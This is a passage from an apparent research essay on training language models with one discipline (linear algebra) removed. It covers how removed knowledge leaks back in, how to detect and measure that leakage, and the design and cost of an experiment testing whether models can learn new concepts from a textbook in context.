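Vintage models have a similar problem with dates. Levine and colleagues write that later knowledge, such as talkie's knowledge of Roosevelt's presidency, can get into a historical corpus through modern documents that carry old dates or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

Even well-kept archives contain wrong dates. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of how later information contaminates language models, drew its corpus from the Federal Reserve's own index of documents and found 28 files with minutes stored under the date of an earlier conference call, 3 to 66 days before the minutes' release. That error is serious in a forecasting test, where the minutes may contain the answer, but it would hardly matter in a test with a cutoff a century ago.

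Digitisation adds text that was not in the original. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their scanned books. They report that an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still wrote "Digitized by Google". Such phrases are harmless, but they show that a file with an old date can contain new text.

### Neighbouring fields and other languages

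A computer graphics manual may teach readers to rotate a picture by multiplying its coordinates by a matrix. A filter that classifies whole documents would probably label the manual as graphics and keep it. Rathi and Radford conclude from their medical experiments that models can learn effectively from such short passages in documents on other subjects.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, September 2026) showed that deleting every sentence that states a result from the field isn't enough, even for single facts. The researchers took a model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, from which they had removed 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, in several ways. They then tested the model on these facts in Persian, offering one right answer and four similar wrong ones,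 so guessing gives 20%.

| Persian text in the further training | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | – | 26.0% |
| All of it | 0% | 46.6% |
| No sentence that names both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| No sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences removed, all those naming a subject or answer kept | 7.79% | 47.2% |

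Deleting the sentences that name both Einstein and Princeton left about two thirds of the improvement that the full Persian text had produced. The model might have carried some of these facts over from English, so Oji and colleagues looked separately at the facts it got wrong in English. On those, it still scored 30.1% in Persian after this deletion, but only 24.4% after every sentence naming the subject was deleted, compared with 24.1% for the English-only model. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model had combined neighbouring sentences, such as one that names Einstein and a second that gives the place where "he" died.

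The random-removal control shows that losing 8% of the text did not in itself lower the score. But removing every mention deleted 14 times as much text as removing the joint mentions, and that was for only 437 subjects. A discipline has thousands of terms, and some, such as "matrix" and "vector", have other meanings, so complete removal would delete a lot of unrelated text.

The study also suggests that knowledge can leak in through other languages. After every Persian mention of the facts was removed, the model scored 39.9% on facts it knew in English and 24.4% on facts it did not. The English-only model showed a gap of only 3 points, so little of the 15.5-point gap is due to some facts being easier. A limited amount of knowledge had crossed from English into Persian, despite the different script. If a filter removes linear algebra only from English text, the model may still learn some of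 it from French or Russian.

### Tokenizers and transcription

Developers build the vocabulary of a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, by repeatedly merging letter sequences that often occur together in a sample of text. A tokenizer built on modern text may therefore have single tokens for words that the filtered corpus never uses. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built their own 32,000-token vocabulary from text published before their cutoff, although they took the rules for the first rough splitting from a modern tokenizer.

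A tokenizer built on unfiltered text probably leaks very little about the removed field, because a token that never occurs in training acquires no meaning. It is more likely to handicap the model. If "eigenvector" is a single token, the textbook contains a token the model has never trained on, whereas a tokenizer built on the filtered text would split the word into familiar pieces. Training also teaches the model to give unused tokens a very low probability, so it would hardly ever write the word in an answer. A tokenizer built on the filtered text avoids both problems, provided the unablated twin uses it too.

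Transcription can add content that the original document doesn't contain. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compares a system built for transcription with Qwen, a general model that reads both images and text. Qwen filled in many unclear words with likely ones and changed old spellings to modern ones. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which studies damaged Uruguayan documents, links invented text to the same reliance on likely language. An invented name or year barely changes the character error rate (CER), the usual measure of transcription quality. Levine and colleagues are building their own transcription system for old text to keep modern facts out. The risk is smaller for a field removed from the modern web, since most of that text was digital from the start.

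### Training after pretraining

Most models learn to answer questions from example answers, often written by another model. A teacher model that knows linear algebra may use it in any answer, for instance by setting up a question about shop prices as a matrix. A judge model can also pass on removed knowledge through its scores, as may have happened with GPT-1900. Screening the examples with a modern model only partly solves the problem. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to filter out examples with knowledge from after 2000, and acknowledges that the filter may have misjudged some.

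The effect of a few such examples is uncertain. In *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress medical knowledge, the largest filtered model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one after further training on only 0.10 million tokens of them, the length of 200 answers of 500 tokens. But the filtered Wikipedia models of Shilov and colleagues needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The studies used different models and subjects, and part of the quick recovery in *DETER* may come from the model learning how medical papers are written. Neither figure gives a safe amount, but the lower one is small enough that someone should check every example for the removed field. This is practical for a thousand examples but not for a few hundred thousand. TypewriterLM's developers automated much of that check by limiting its example answers to words from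 old passages.

### Near-copies of the test questions

Test questions can leak into the training data separately from the field. Developers usually check for this by searching the data for the questions' exact wording. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that such a search can miss paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and answers copied from other models.

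In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (February 2026) measured how common near-copies of test questions are in training data. They counted a training example as a near-copy, or semantic duplicate, if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one test question asks for a program that flattens a list of lists into a single list, and the training data contained a program that does this by a different method, with different names.

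Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and all the data from its later training. Every question in MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, had at least one near-copy, as did 76% of the harder problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Olmo 3's developers had already screened this data for test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues then tried seven screening methods on the near-copies, including those of several large laboratories, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

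They then trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Training on texts that merely resembled the questions made almost no difference. They also tested a lower rate, four near-copies of each chosen question in 10,000 training examples, which matched their estimate for natural data. Compared with clean training, this raised accuracy on the other half of the questions by 10 to 11 points in three models.

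That last result needs some caution because the near-copies made up 5% of the training examples, as many questions had four each, and part of Olmo's advantage arose because the clean model's score fell during training. On a set of logic puzzles, near-copies hardly helped, and one kind lowered the score by over eight points. Still, a field-ablated model could gain ten points on a test for reasons unrelated to the textbook in its context.

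Near-copies are hard to filter by subject because they may not look like the field. Suppose that each month 10% of bakery A's customers switch to bakery B, and 20% of B's switch to A. In the long run A has two thirds of the customers, because equal numbers then move each way. In linear algebra, the long-run shares form an eigenvector of the matrix of switching rates. A business textbook might contain this puzzle without any term that a filter would detect, and a model that had learned to solve it could answer the matching eigenvector question.

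### Prompts written with hindsight

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) repeats the usual account of how Max Planck came to the quantum. In that account, classical physics predicted that a hot body gives off ever more energy at higher frequencies, without limit, but measurements contradicted this. Planck resolved the contradiction by supposing that bodies exchange energy only in packets, an idea Einstein later applied to light.

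A prompt that presented the problem this way would help the model by identifying the theory that fails and the measurements that matter, as the photoelectric prompts did for GPT-1900. Physicists in 1900 had no such summary. Planck was trying to fit new low-frequency measurements that an earlier formula did not match, and the contradiction at high frequencies was not named the ultraviolet catastrophe until 1911.

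Experimenters can reduce such hints by choosing the evidence with a fixed rule, such as including every measurement of heat radiation that certain journals published in the 1890s. The choice of heat radiation is still a hint, but a much smaller one. If the model can use tools, experimenters also have to remove leftover files, such as the old logs that ARIA's agents tried to read.

### Ways to look for leaks

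The model's loss on text about the field is the easiest thing to measure. If the ablated model predicts a linear algebra text better than expected, some of the field has probably leaked into its training data. But most words in the text are ordinary, so a few leaked theorems barely change the average loss. A high loss can also mislead, since the model may give the field's vocabulary a very low probability even if it has learned some of the ideas under other names. Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting a correction to the probabilities of individual tokens before comparing losses.

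A related method, described in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), can reveal that a model trained on a particular document by giving it about half of the text and having it reconstruct the rest. The experimenter must already have the document, and the method may miss a model that learned the idea but not the wording.

Recall questions test for ideas more directly, though they depend on what the model can put into words. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained only on Classical Chinese that explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of the rules for ritual jade. Clearly wrong answers like these are some evidence that the corpus is clean, but it could still contain fragments that the model failed to connect with the question.

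Multiple-choice questions can overstate a leak when the wrong answers are easy to rule out, because a model can then guess from associations. For instance, a Persian name suggests an Iranian birthplace, which helps only if the other options are outside Iran. When Oji and colleagues replaced similar wrong answers with random ones, accuracy after every mention was removed from the training data rose from 32.4% to 42.4%.

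A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept, such as whether a matrix is invertible, from the model's internal activity. It can find knowledge that never appears in the model's answers. But it can also succeed because the concept is easy to work out from the input text, so Marosi and Antal compared each probe with one trained in the same way on a random network. Probes can also miss knowledge, either because no one thought to look for the concept or because the knowledge takes a form that a simple classifier can't read.

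An experimenter can also plant markers before filtering, for example by adding an invented theorem with an invented name to a thousand documents on linear algebra. Counting the copies that survive shows how well the filter works on documents of that kind. Asking the trained model about the theorem then shows whether the chosen test can detect a leak of that size. Markers can't reveal much about documents that nobody recognised as linear algebra, because nobody would have planted markers in them.

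The most direct way to find missed text is to search the filtered corpus, but random sampling is inefficient. In the illustration with 500 billion tokens, the missed text makes up about one token in 20,000. If it were concentrated in whole documents of average length, someone who read 10,000 random documents would probably find none of it. It is better to search for text similar to the field's material or to the test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the closest match was a near-copy for only 28% of CodeForces problems, but the hundred closest matches included a near-copy for 76%. The language model they used to check the matches missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training example covered only part of the test problem or a more general one. Searching also requires access to the training data, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the commercial developers who mention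 filtering give no precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

### Estimating the effect of what remains

None of these methods can show that nothing got through, but an experimenter can measure the effect of a known amount of leaked text. Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the permitted English stories plus a known number of Spanish tokens, increasing that number with each model. The resulting curve shows how loss on Spanish depends on the amount of Spanish in the training data. For field ablation, an experimenter could train small models with 10%, 3% and 1% of the field left in, plot a similar curve for the open-book score, and extrapolate it to 0%.

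In Marosi and Antal's formula for chess, the odds of a correct response rise linearly with the share of examples kept. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds are 0.50 for a model trained on 3% of the field and 0.30 for one trained on 1%. Each percentage point then adds 0.10, so a model trained on none of the field would have odds of 0.20, or a 17% chance. But if the filter had missed another 1% that nobody labelled, the true shares would be 4% and 2%, and the odds at zero would be only 0.10, or a 9% chance. The experimenter therefore needs a separate estimate of what the filter missed, and planted markers could supply part of it.

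Test scores may not rise in proportion to the amount of leaked text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as with none, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to near the maximum. Testing only the smaller amounts would have made contamination look harmless.

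Contamination showed up in loss much earlier than in accuracy. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models had lower loss on its solutions than the researchers estimated a model could reach with unlimited training on clean text. Experimenters should therefore plot loss as well as accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the problems or changing their numbers returned scores to the level of uncontaminated models. Their models had memorised solutions word for word, while Olmo 3 had improved on questions it had never seen. The difference may come from model size or from the written-out reasoning in Olmo's training examples. Either way, rewording the test questions would expose memorisation but probably not the kind of leak seen in Olmo 3.

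A dose curve from one model may not apply to another. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that deliberately including test questions in the last stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model produced smaller gains than expected, and that the gains tapered off. The size of the corpus also matters, because a filter that misses 1% of a field leaves a hundred times as many tokens in a corpus a hundred times as large. Shilov and colleagues point to research on deliberately planted bad data, where the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If leaked text behaves the same way, a large model needs a more accurate filter than the small models used to measure the curve.

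The text the experimenter puts back should also resemble what the filter misses. A random sample of linear algebra documents would include many textbooks, while the missed passages are more likely to be brief uses of matrices in other subjects. Documents the classifier scored just below its threshold would make a better sample.

### Leakage and inference

A model may also know some linear algebra because it worked it out from permitted text. The test is meant to detect this ability, so counting it as a leak would discard the most interesting result. The chess models trained on games without checks are a clear example. Marosi and Antal replayed every training game with a program and found no checks, so the models must have inferred whatever they knew about answering a check.

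For a discipline, a workable rule is to count what the model learns from a passage as leakage if its author needed the removed concept to write it. A graphics manual that rotates a picture with a matrix is therefore a source of leakage. A schoolbook that solves two equations by eliminating one unknown is not, because its author needed only ordinary algebra. Neither is a recipe typed on a phone whose software multiplies matrices, because the cook needed no linear algebra. For a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a cutoff date, dating the text correctly makes most of this checking unnecessary, because nobody could have relied on a concept that did not exist yet.

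The rule also covers material outside the corpus. A teacher's answer fails if it uses matrices, a judge's preference fails if it depends on knowing the accepted theory, and a prompt fails if its writer needed the discovery to select the evidence. The bakery puzzle passes, because its author could find the answer by equating the numbers of customers who move each way. The experimenter should instead replace the test question, which a model can answer without the concept of an eigenvector.

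Nobody can check every passage in 500 billion tokens against this rule, but an experimenter can check the most relevant ones after a surprising success. Influence functions, which Dai and colleagues used to trace grammatical knowledge to particular sentences, could identify the training passages that contributed most to the model's answer. People who don't know what the model achieved would then judge those passages by the rule. If any fail, the experimenter removes them and similar passages, then trains the model again. If the retrained model still has the ability, it counts as inference. Otherwise, the ability probably came from the leak, provided that it remains when the same amount of other text is removed instead.

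Plotting scores against known shares of leaked text gives a second check. The slope shows how much the leaked text contributes. The score at zero, corrected for guessing and for what the filter missed, shows how much the model infers from permitted text. In a closed-book test, the model made those inferences during pretraining. The recovery fraction excludes them because it subtracts the closed-book score, so the experimenter should report them separately.

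## What a full experiment would require

Nobody has run the experiment described here. Its design combines methods and precautions from the partial studies, and another team could reasonably choose different sizes and thresholds.

### Which field to remove

A programming language, astronomy and linear algebra are three plausible candidates.

| Field | Amount of text | Ease of separation | Ease of scoring | What the model would have to learn |
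|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Small, about 0.2% of Marosi and Antal's web text | Good, since Rust has its own syntax | Automatic: run the program | Mostly new notation |
| Astronomy | Spread across papers, news, calendars and novels | Poor, since much of it uses ordinary words | Mixed: predictions are easy to check, explanations are not | Many facts and a few laws |
| Linear algebra | Few textbooks, but many uses in other subjects | Very poor | Calculations automatic, proofs by hand | Many concepts that build on each other |

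Rust would be the easiest to remove, but removing it would be the least informative. A model trained on other programming languages would already have the concepts of functions, loops and types, so success would resemble talkie's with Python. Astronomy has excellent raw evidence for testing rediscovery, but gravity and acceleration also belong to physics, so a filter would have to delete much of mechanics or leave most of the important ideas in place.

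Linear algebra is the most informative choice because a student can't understand its later concepts without the earlier ones. Suppose two numbers x and y change at every step to 2x + y and x + 2y. Starting from 1 and 0, they become 2 and 1, then 5 and 4, then 14 and 13. Their sum triples each time and their difference stays at 1. After ten steps the sum is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so the numbers are 29,525 and 29,524. In linear algebra the rule is a matrix, and the sum and difference correspond to its two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 3 and 1. A clever reader can notice the pattern in the sum and difference without knowing any linear algebra, but needs the theory to find the right combinations for twenty numbers or to say when they exist.

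It is also the hardest to remove, because physics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning all use it. Deleting every passage that relies on the concept would also remove most of quantum mechanics and machine learning from the model's training data, so the control with random text removed is essential.

The design keeps school algebra, coordinates, simultaneous equations solved by elimination, and the arrows that represent forces in school mechanics. It removes matrices, determinants, vector spaces, linear maps and eigenvectors, whatever name they appear under. The team first does a cheap trial run, removing Rust from the training data, to find faults in its filter and tests before paying to train the larger models.

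### Compute and price

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For a model of talkie's size, that gives

6 × 13 billion parameters × 260 billion tokens ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into dollars by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, of which pretraining uses 15% to 35%, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The central price in the table below assumes 25% of peak speed and a rent of $2.25 an hour.

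| Training run | Operations | Central price | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | $51,000 | $24,000–$114,000 |
| 30 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10²³ | $1.4 million | $0.65–3.0 million |
| Largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion | $0.6–2.8 billion |
| Unofficial estimate for the largest runs of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | $3.3 billion | $1.6–7.3 billion |

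The third row is Grok 4, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, lists as the largest known training run. The last row comes from Vladimir Nesov's forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, which attributes that amount to "probably Mythos 5", a model from Anthropic. Nesov infers the figure from hardware, so it is much less certain. The frontier prices are rough. Reinforcement learning would raise them because it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Improvements in chips would lower them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year.

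A $51,000 model would probably be too weak. talkie's modern twin, which cost about that much to train by this formula, solved less than a quarter of simple programming problems even with 100 attempts at each. The design therefore uses the second row, with 30 billion parameters. It needs four such runs: two field-ablated models with different random starting weights, one unablated twin and one control. Together they would cost about $5.5 million. (A model with a removable part could save a run, but it might not learn from context as a never-taught model does.)

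That budget covers only the final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 10% to 23% of research computing spending at three AI companies, with most of the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A team that copied a published training recipe could avoid much of that other spending. At frontier scale, even a company that already had the twin would have to spend about another billion dollars to train a model that knows less than its existing one.

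### Fitting the textbook into the context

The textbook test can't be run on the existing vintage models, whatever their ability to learn, because a linear algebra textbook of about 200,000 tokens is far too long for them. Luo and colleagues report that TypewriterLM can process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* gives a limit of 2,048. The book would have to be split into 25 pieces for the first model and 98 for the second, even without leaving room for a question.

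Supplying only the relevant pages would make the book fit but would change the task. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) tested this on 300 problems, using the structure of textbooks to select passages. Scores rose by six percentage points in analysis and topology and by less in other subjects. Passages with the same number of tokens, picked at random from the same book or the nearby chapter, sometimes made no difference or lowered the score, so much of the benefit came from the selection. In a field-ablation test, a selector that identifies the theorem a problem needs would be doing part of the task for the model.

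Another way around the limit is to compress the book. *Cartridges* (2025) trained a compact memory on a 484,000-token grammar textbook for a model that can process only 128,000 tokens. The model translated about as well with this memory as with a hand-shortened, 60,000-token version of the book in its context. But because the memory is trained, success with this method would not show that the model could learn by reading.

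The 30-billion-parameter models therefore need a context of about 256,000 tokens. Developers usually extend a model's context late in training by training it further on long documents. In this experiment, those documents would be books on subjects other than the removed discipline.

### How well models learn from whole books

A long context doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from what is in it. The best recent evidence comes from Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*. They scanned a previously undigitised 373-page grammar of Kanuri, a language of central Africa. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the whole grammar, more than 300,000 tokens, in context along with a dictionary. A linguist who knew almost no Kanuri translated 102 sentences using the same materials. They scored the translations with chrF, as in the Kalamang tests.

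| Translator | chrF |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without the materials | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and whole grammar | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and only the grammar's example sentences | 19.2 |
| Linguist with dictionary and whole grammar | 19.3 |

The model nearly matched the linguist, but both did badly. Most of the sentences were much harder than those in a grammar book, and native speakers usually preferred a native translation to either. Adding the explanations to the examples slightly lowered the score, so most of the benefit again came from the examples. On Kalamang itself, however, GPT-4.1 scored 58.2 with both the grammar and the sentence pairs, slightly above the earlier human score, so a model can evidently get a lot from a whole book.

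*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests that a book's length could lower scores even if the model finds the right page. The longest contexts in Dou and colleagues' CL-bench have 65,000 tokens, about a third of a textbook, and models often failed because they did not use the information in them.

*TaoBench* (2026) gave theorem-proving models a textbook's own mathematical definitions, which differ from those in the standard library of formal mathematics. Removing the textbook's definitions lowered scores only modestly, and including them could even be harmful. When models succeeded without them, they often used the standard library to avoid the hard part of the exercise. A field-ablated model has no standard version of the concept to fall back on, so it might rely more on the textbook's definitions. The experiment is therefore worth running, because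 results from ordinary models may not predict its outcome.

### Practice at learning, without the field

The models also need training in reasoning and in using reference material, and this training must not teach them linear algebra. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, show how to do something similar with languages. They had two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, translate 11 languages using dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. They trained one version of each model by reinforcement learning, with the chrF score as the reward, and another by supervised learning to reproduce the correct translation.

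They then tested the models on five languages from unrelated families, again with reference material in the prompt. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 18 before training, 27 after reinforcement learning and 9 after supervised training. Without the reference material, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored only 12, so it had learned to use the material better. Supervised training seems to have taught the model the training languages but made it worse at using reference material.

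These prompts contained short extracts, averaging about 2,800 tokens of grammar, and the training used about 24,000 examples. No one seems to have measured how much practice a model needs before it can learn from 200,000 tokens, so the design uses a stopping rule. All four models practise on grammars, tax rules, board games and mathematics outside linear algebra. The control practises until it can make good use of a newly scanned grammar that it has never seen, and the other three receive exactly the same amount of training.

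A program checks the answers, and each model writes its own reasoning, so no teacher or judge can pass on knowledge of matrices. The problems still need screening. A model might also invent some linear algebra while practising, so it takes the closed-book test before and after this stage.

### The tests

All four models take the tests closed-book, and then with the full textbook, its solved exercises alone, or tables of raw evidence in context. The design also tests them with the textbook without its solved exercises, and with a textbook of the same length on an unrelated subject. The unrelated textbook measures how much context length alone lowers scores.

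A copy of each ablated model also trains on the linear algebra textbook, then takes the test with the book in context. If a model fails with the book only in context, its copy's result helps show whether the model can't form the concepts without changing its weights or whether one book is too little for it to learn from by any method. The copies write their own summaries and exercises for this training, so the book is the only outside material added.

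Each level of acquisition has its own score. To test looking up, the models give short answers to questions about stated definitions and theorems. To test applying, a program generates 400 new calculations and checks the models' answers. If the ablated model scores 10% closed-book and 55% with the textbook, and the twin scores 80% with the textbook, the recovery fraction is 0.64, with a sampling margin of about ±0.08.

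To test extension, the experimenter removes chapters from the textbook and asks the model to prove results from them. One such result is that two eigenvectors u and v of a symmetric matrix A are perpendicular if their eigenvalues λ and μ differ. Symmetry means that (Au)·v = u·(Av). The left side equals λ(u·v) and the right side equals μ(u·v), so (λ − μ)(u·v) = 0, and u·v must be zero since λ and μ differ. The proof is short, but the model has to come up with the comparison between (Au)·v and u·(Av). Mathematicians grade the proofs without knowing who or what wrote them. A proof assistant would be a poor substitute for these graders because its library contains the removed field.

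In the rediscovery test, the model sees many tables like the one that starts 1, 0; 2, 1; 5, 4, some with three or more quantities, and writes a general method for predicting later rows. A fresh copy of the model, given only that write-up, then applies the method to new tables, so a lucky guess about one table would not pass.

### Students with the same book

Sixty students who know school algebra but no linear algebra take the same tests with the same book. Half get one day with it, which is closer to the model's single reading. The other half study it for eight weeks, so they can practise and remember the material in a way that a model with fixed weights can't. A third group, who have already passed a linear algebra course, also take the tests with the book open. They are the human equivalent of the twin, so the experimenter can calculate a recovery fraction for people.

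Shaw and colleagues point out that if a person does better than the model with the same book, the model has missed something that can be learned from it. If they do equally well, however, the book may lack what both of them needed. Their study tested only one linguist, and testing a group of students would also show how much people differ.

### Verdicts fixed in advance

The team publishes its criteria before training the models. The results count only if the twin with the textbook scores at least 40 points above the ablated models without it, and if the ablated models match the control to within three points on unrelated subjects. The ablated models must also learn from the unseen grammar about as well as the control does, because otherwise a failure with linear algebra might reflect a general weakness. The scores must also hold up after correction for leaked text.

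The main verdict depends on extension, because Byrnes's prediction is about questions the textbooks don't answer. R is the recovery fraction. Both ablated models have to meet the criterion.

| R with the textbook in context | R after also training on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | Any | The model can learn new concepts from context |
| At most 0.2 | At least 0.5 | Evidence for Byrnes: the concepts have to be in the weights |
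| At most 0.2 | At most 0.2 | One book was too little, so the question stays open |
| Any other combination | | Inconclusive |

The team would judge rediscovery separately. A success would count in the model's favour once the team had traced the training passages behind it and found no leak. A failure would count against the model only if the twin or the students succeeded with the same tables, since otherwise the evidence may have been too hard to interpret.

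## What the results would say about automated research

AI systems can already find new results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's model Claude found the proof with his guidance. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

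The experiment would test whether a model with fixed weights can learn a new body of concepts from its context and keep building on it. A single proof, even a very hard one, may not require this, but a research programme that lasts for years usually does, because researchers state its later questions using concepts they formed earlier.

### The case for learning in the weights

In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes gives a reason for expecting the ablated model to fail. A linear algebra textbook explains most of its terms using its other terms, so a sentence about matrices and row operations means nothing to a reader who knows neither. A human student overcomes this over several weeks because their brain changes as they study, and the same sentence means more on the second reading. The model's weights don't change, so it is no better prepared to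 understand the textbook at the last token it produces than at the first.

While the model computes one token, each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, for this token or earlier ones. If the model has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, each step uses up some of the layers. Byrnes thinks the model runs out of layers before it reaches eigenvectors. He also thinks that writing out its reasoning wouldn't help, because the notes are only more text for the same weights to process.

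As evidence, he points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models do worse in large private codebases full of conventions that aren't on the internet. Both facts fit his theory, but they fit equally well with the milder theory that models can learn concepts from context, though less efficiently than in training.

### Notes, long contexts and teams of agents

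The main reply in the same discussion is that each token the model writes carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A model with 100 layers therefore performs 100 sequential steps for one token and a million for 10,000 tokens. However, only the token itself returns to the bottom layer, and one choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits. The activity in the top layer consists of thousands of numbers.

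One commenter replies that a model might make up for that loss by choosing its words well. If it writes that a matrix is a rule for turning one arrow into another, its lower layers may form a usable idea of a matrix from that sentence, which later steps can look up. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing explanations that suit them, and for trying another explanation when the first fails. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this.

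The two sides therefore disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors, in a single pass through the layers, to a model that has never trained on linear algebra. Byrnes says none could. The textbook condition tests one candidate, and the experimenter could add the model's own notes as another. Sorting the test questions by how many new concepts separate them from school algebra would also help. If the obstacle is too few layers, scores should fall steadily as that number rises, and a model with more layers but the same number of weights should cope with more new concepts. If neither happens, the model has failed for some other reason.

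The existing experiments don't settle whether a model can learn new concepts from context. talkie only edited the Python examples in its prompt, and GPT-1900 may have learned its physics from the rewards. Newer models do learn small sets of rules from context quickly. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model used fewer actions than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. But each ARC-AGI-3 game has only a few rules.

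*When Memories Get Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Teams of agents extend this idea by spreading the work over many contexts. If all the agents have the same weights, they also have the same gaps, so if one copy can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors, the other 9,999 can't either. A team's advantage is that it can write thousands of different explanations and keep whichever one works.

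The same commenter doubts that automated AI research needs this kind of learning. Statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, which are all in the models' weights, and many useful improvements may require no others. If so, an ablated model could fail completely at linear algebra while unablated models automated most of AI research.

### Einstein, Planck and the missing step

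In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues more broadly that language models are structurally incapable of one kind of abduction, proposing a new rule. The argument is based on the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Suppose a mint stamps a star on all its coins. Deduction applies this rule to predict a star on the next coin from that mint. Induction arrives at the rule after many coins. Abduction in its other sense explains a surprise, as when someone digs up a coin with a star and concludes that it probably came from that mint.

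Zahavy's case study is general relativity. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not have come up with them because it has no physical experience to draw on in imagining such a scene. Zahavy proposes letting models act inside realistic simulated worlds.

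This argument draws a general requirement from one person's route to one theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* describes a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations differently. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory, described gravity as the exchange of a particle, and worked out the consequences without using a falling observer. The example is weaker because Feynman already knew which equations he had to reach, but it does show that a largely deductive path exists.

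*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* adds the example of Planck, whose idea of energy packets came from mathematics and measurements. Its own theory is that a system can produce a new axiom only if larger errors make it use more energy (∂E/∂ε > 0, where E is the energy an operation uses and ε is the error in its output). A model with fixed weights uses as much electricity to write a false sentence as a true one, so it doesn't meet this condition. The paper cites an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on the most unfamiliar ones, while the uncertainty in its choice of tokens hardly changed.

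That experiment is good evidence that such a model gives little sign when a problem is beyond its abilities, but weak evidence that the remedy has to involve energy. A proof checker doesn't use more power when a proof fails more badly, yet its rejection is enough to make an agent drop the proof and try something else. Nobody has tested the proposed condition.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* finds no fundamental limit on AI's creativity. It sorts discoveries into new solutions (category A), new equations or laws (category B) and new principles or mathematical frameworks (category C), and as of July 2026 it could name no AI discovery in category C. It attributes this to the difficulty of judging which new ideas are worth years of work, since the ideas themselves are easy to produce. Good physicists have a feeling for this but rarely write it down, so models have little text to learn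 it from.

### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

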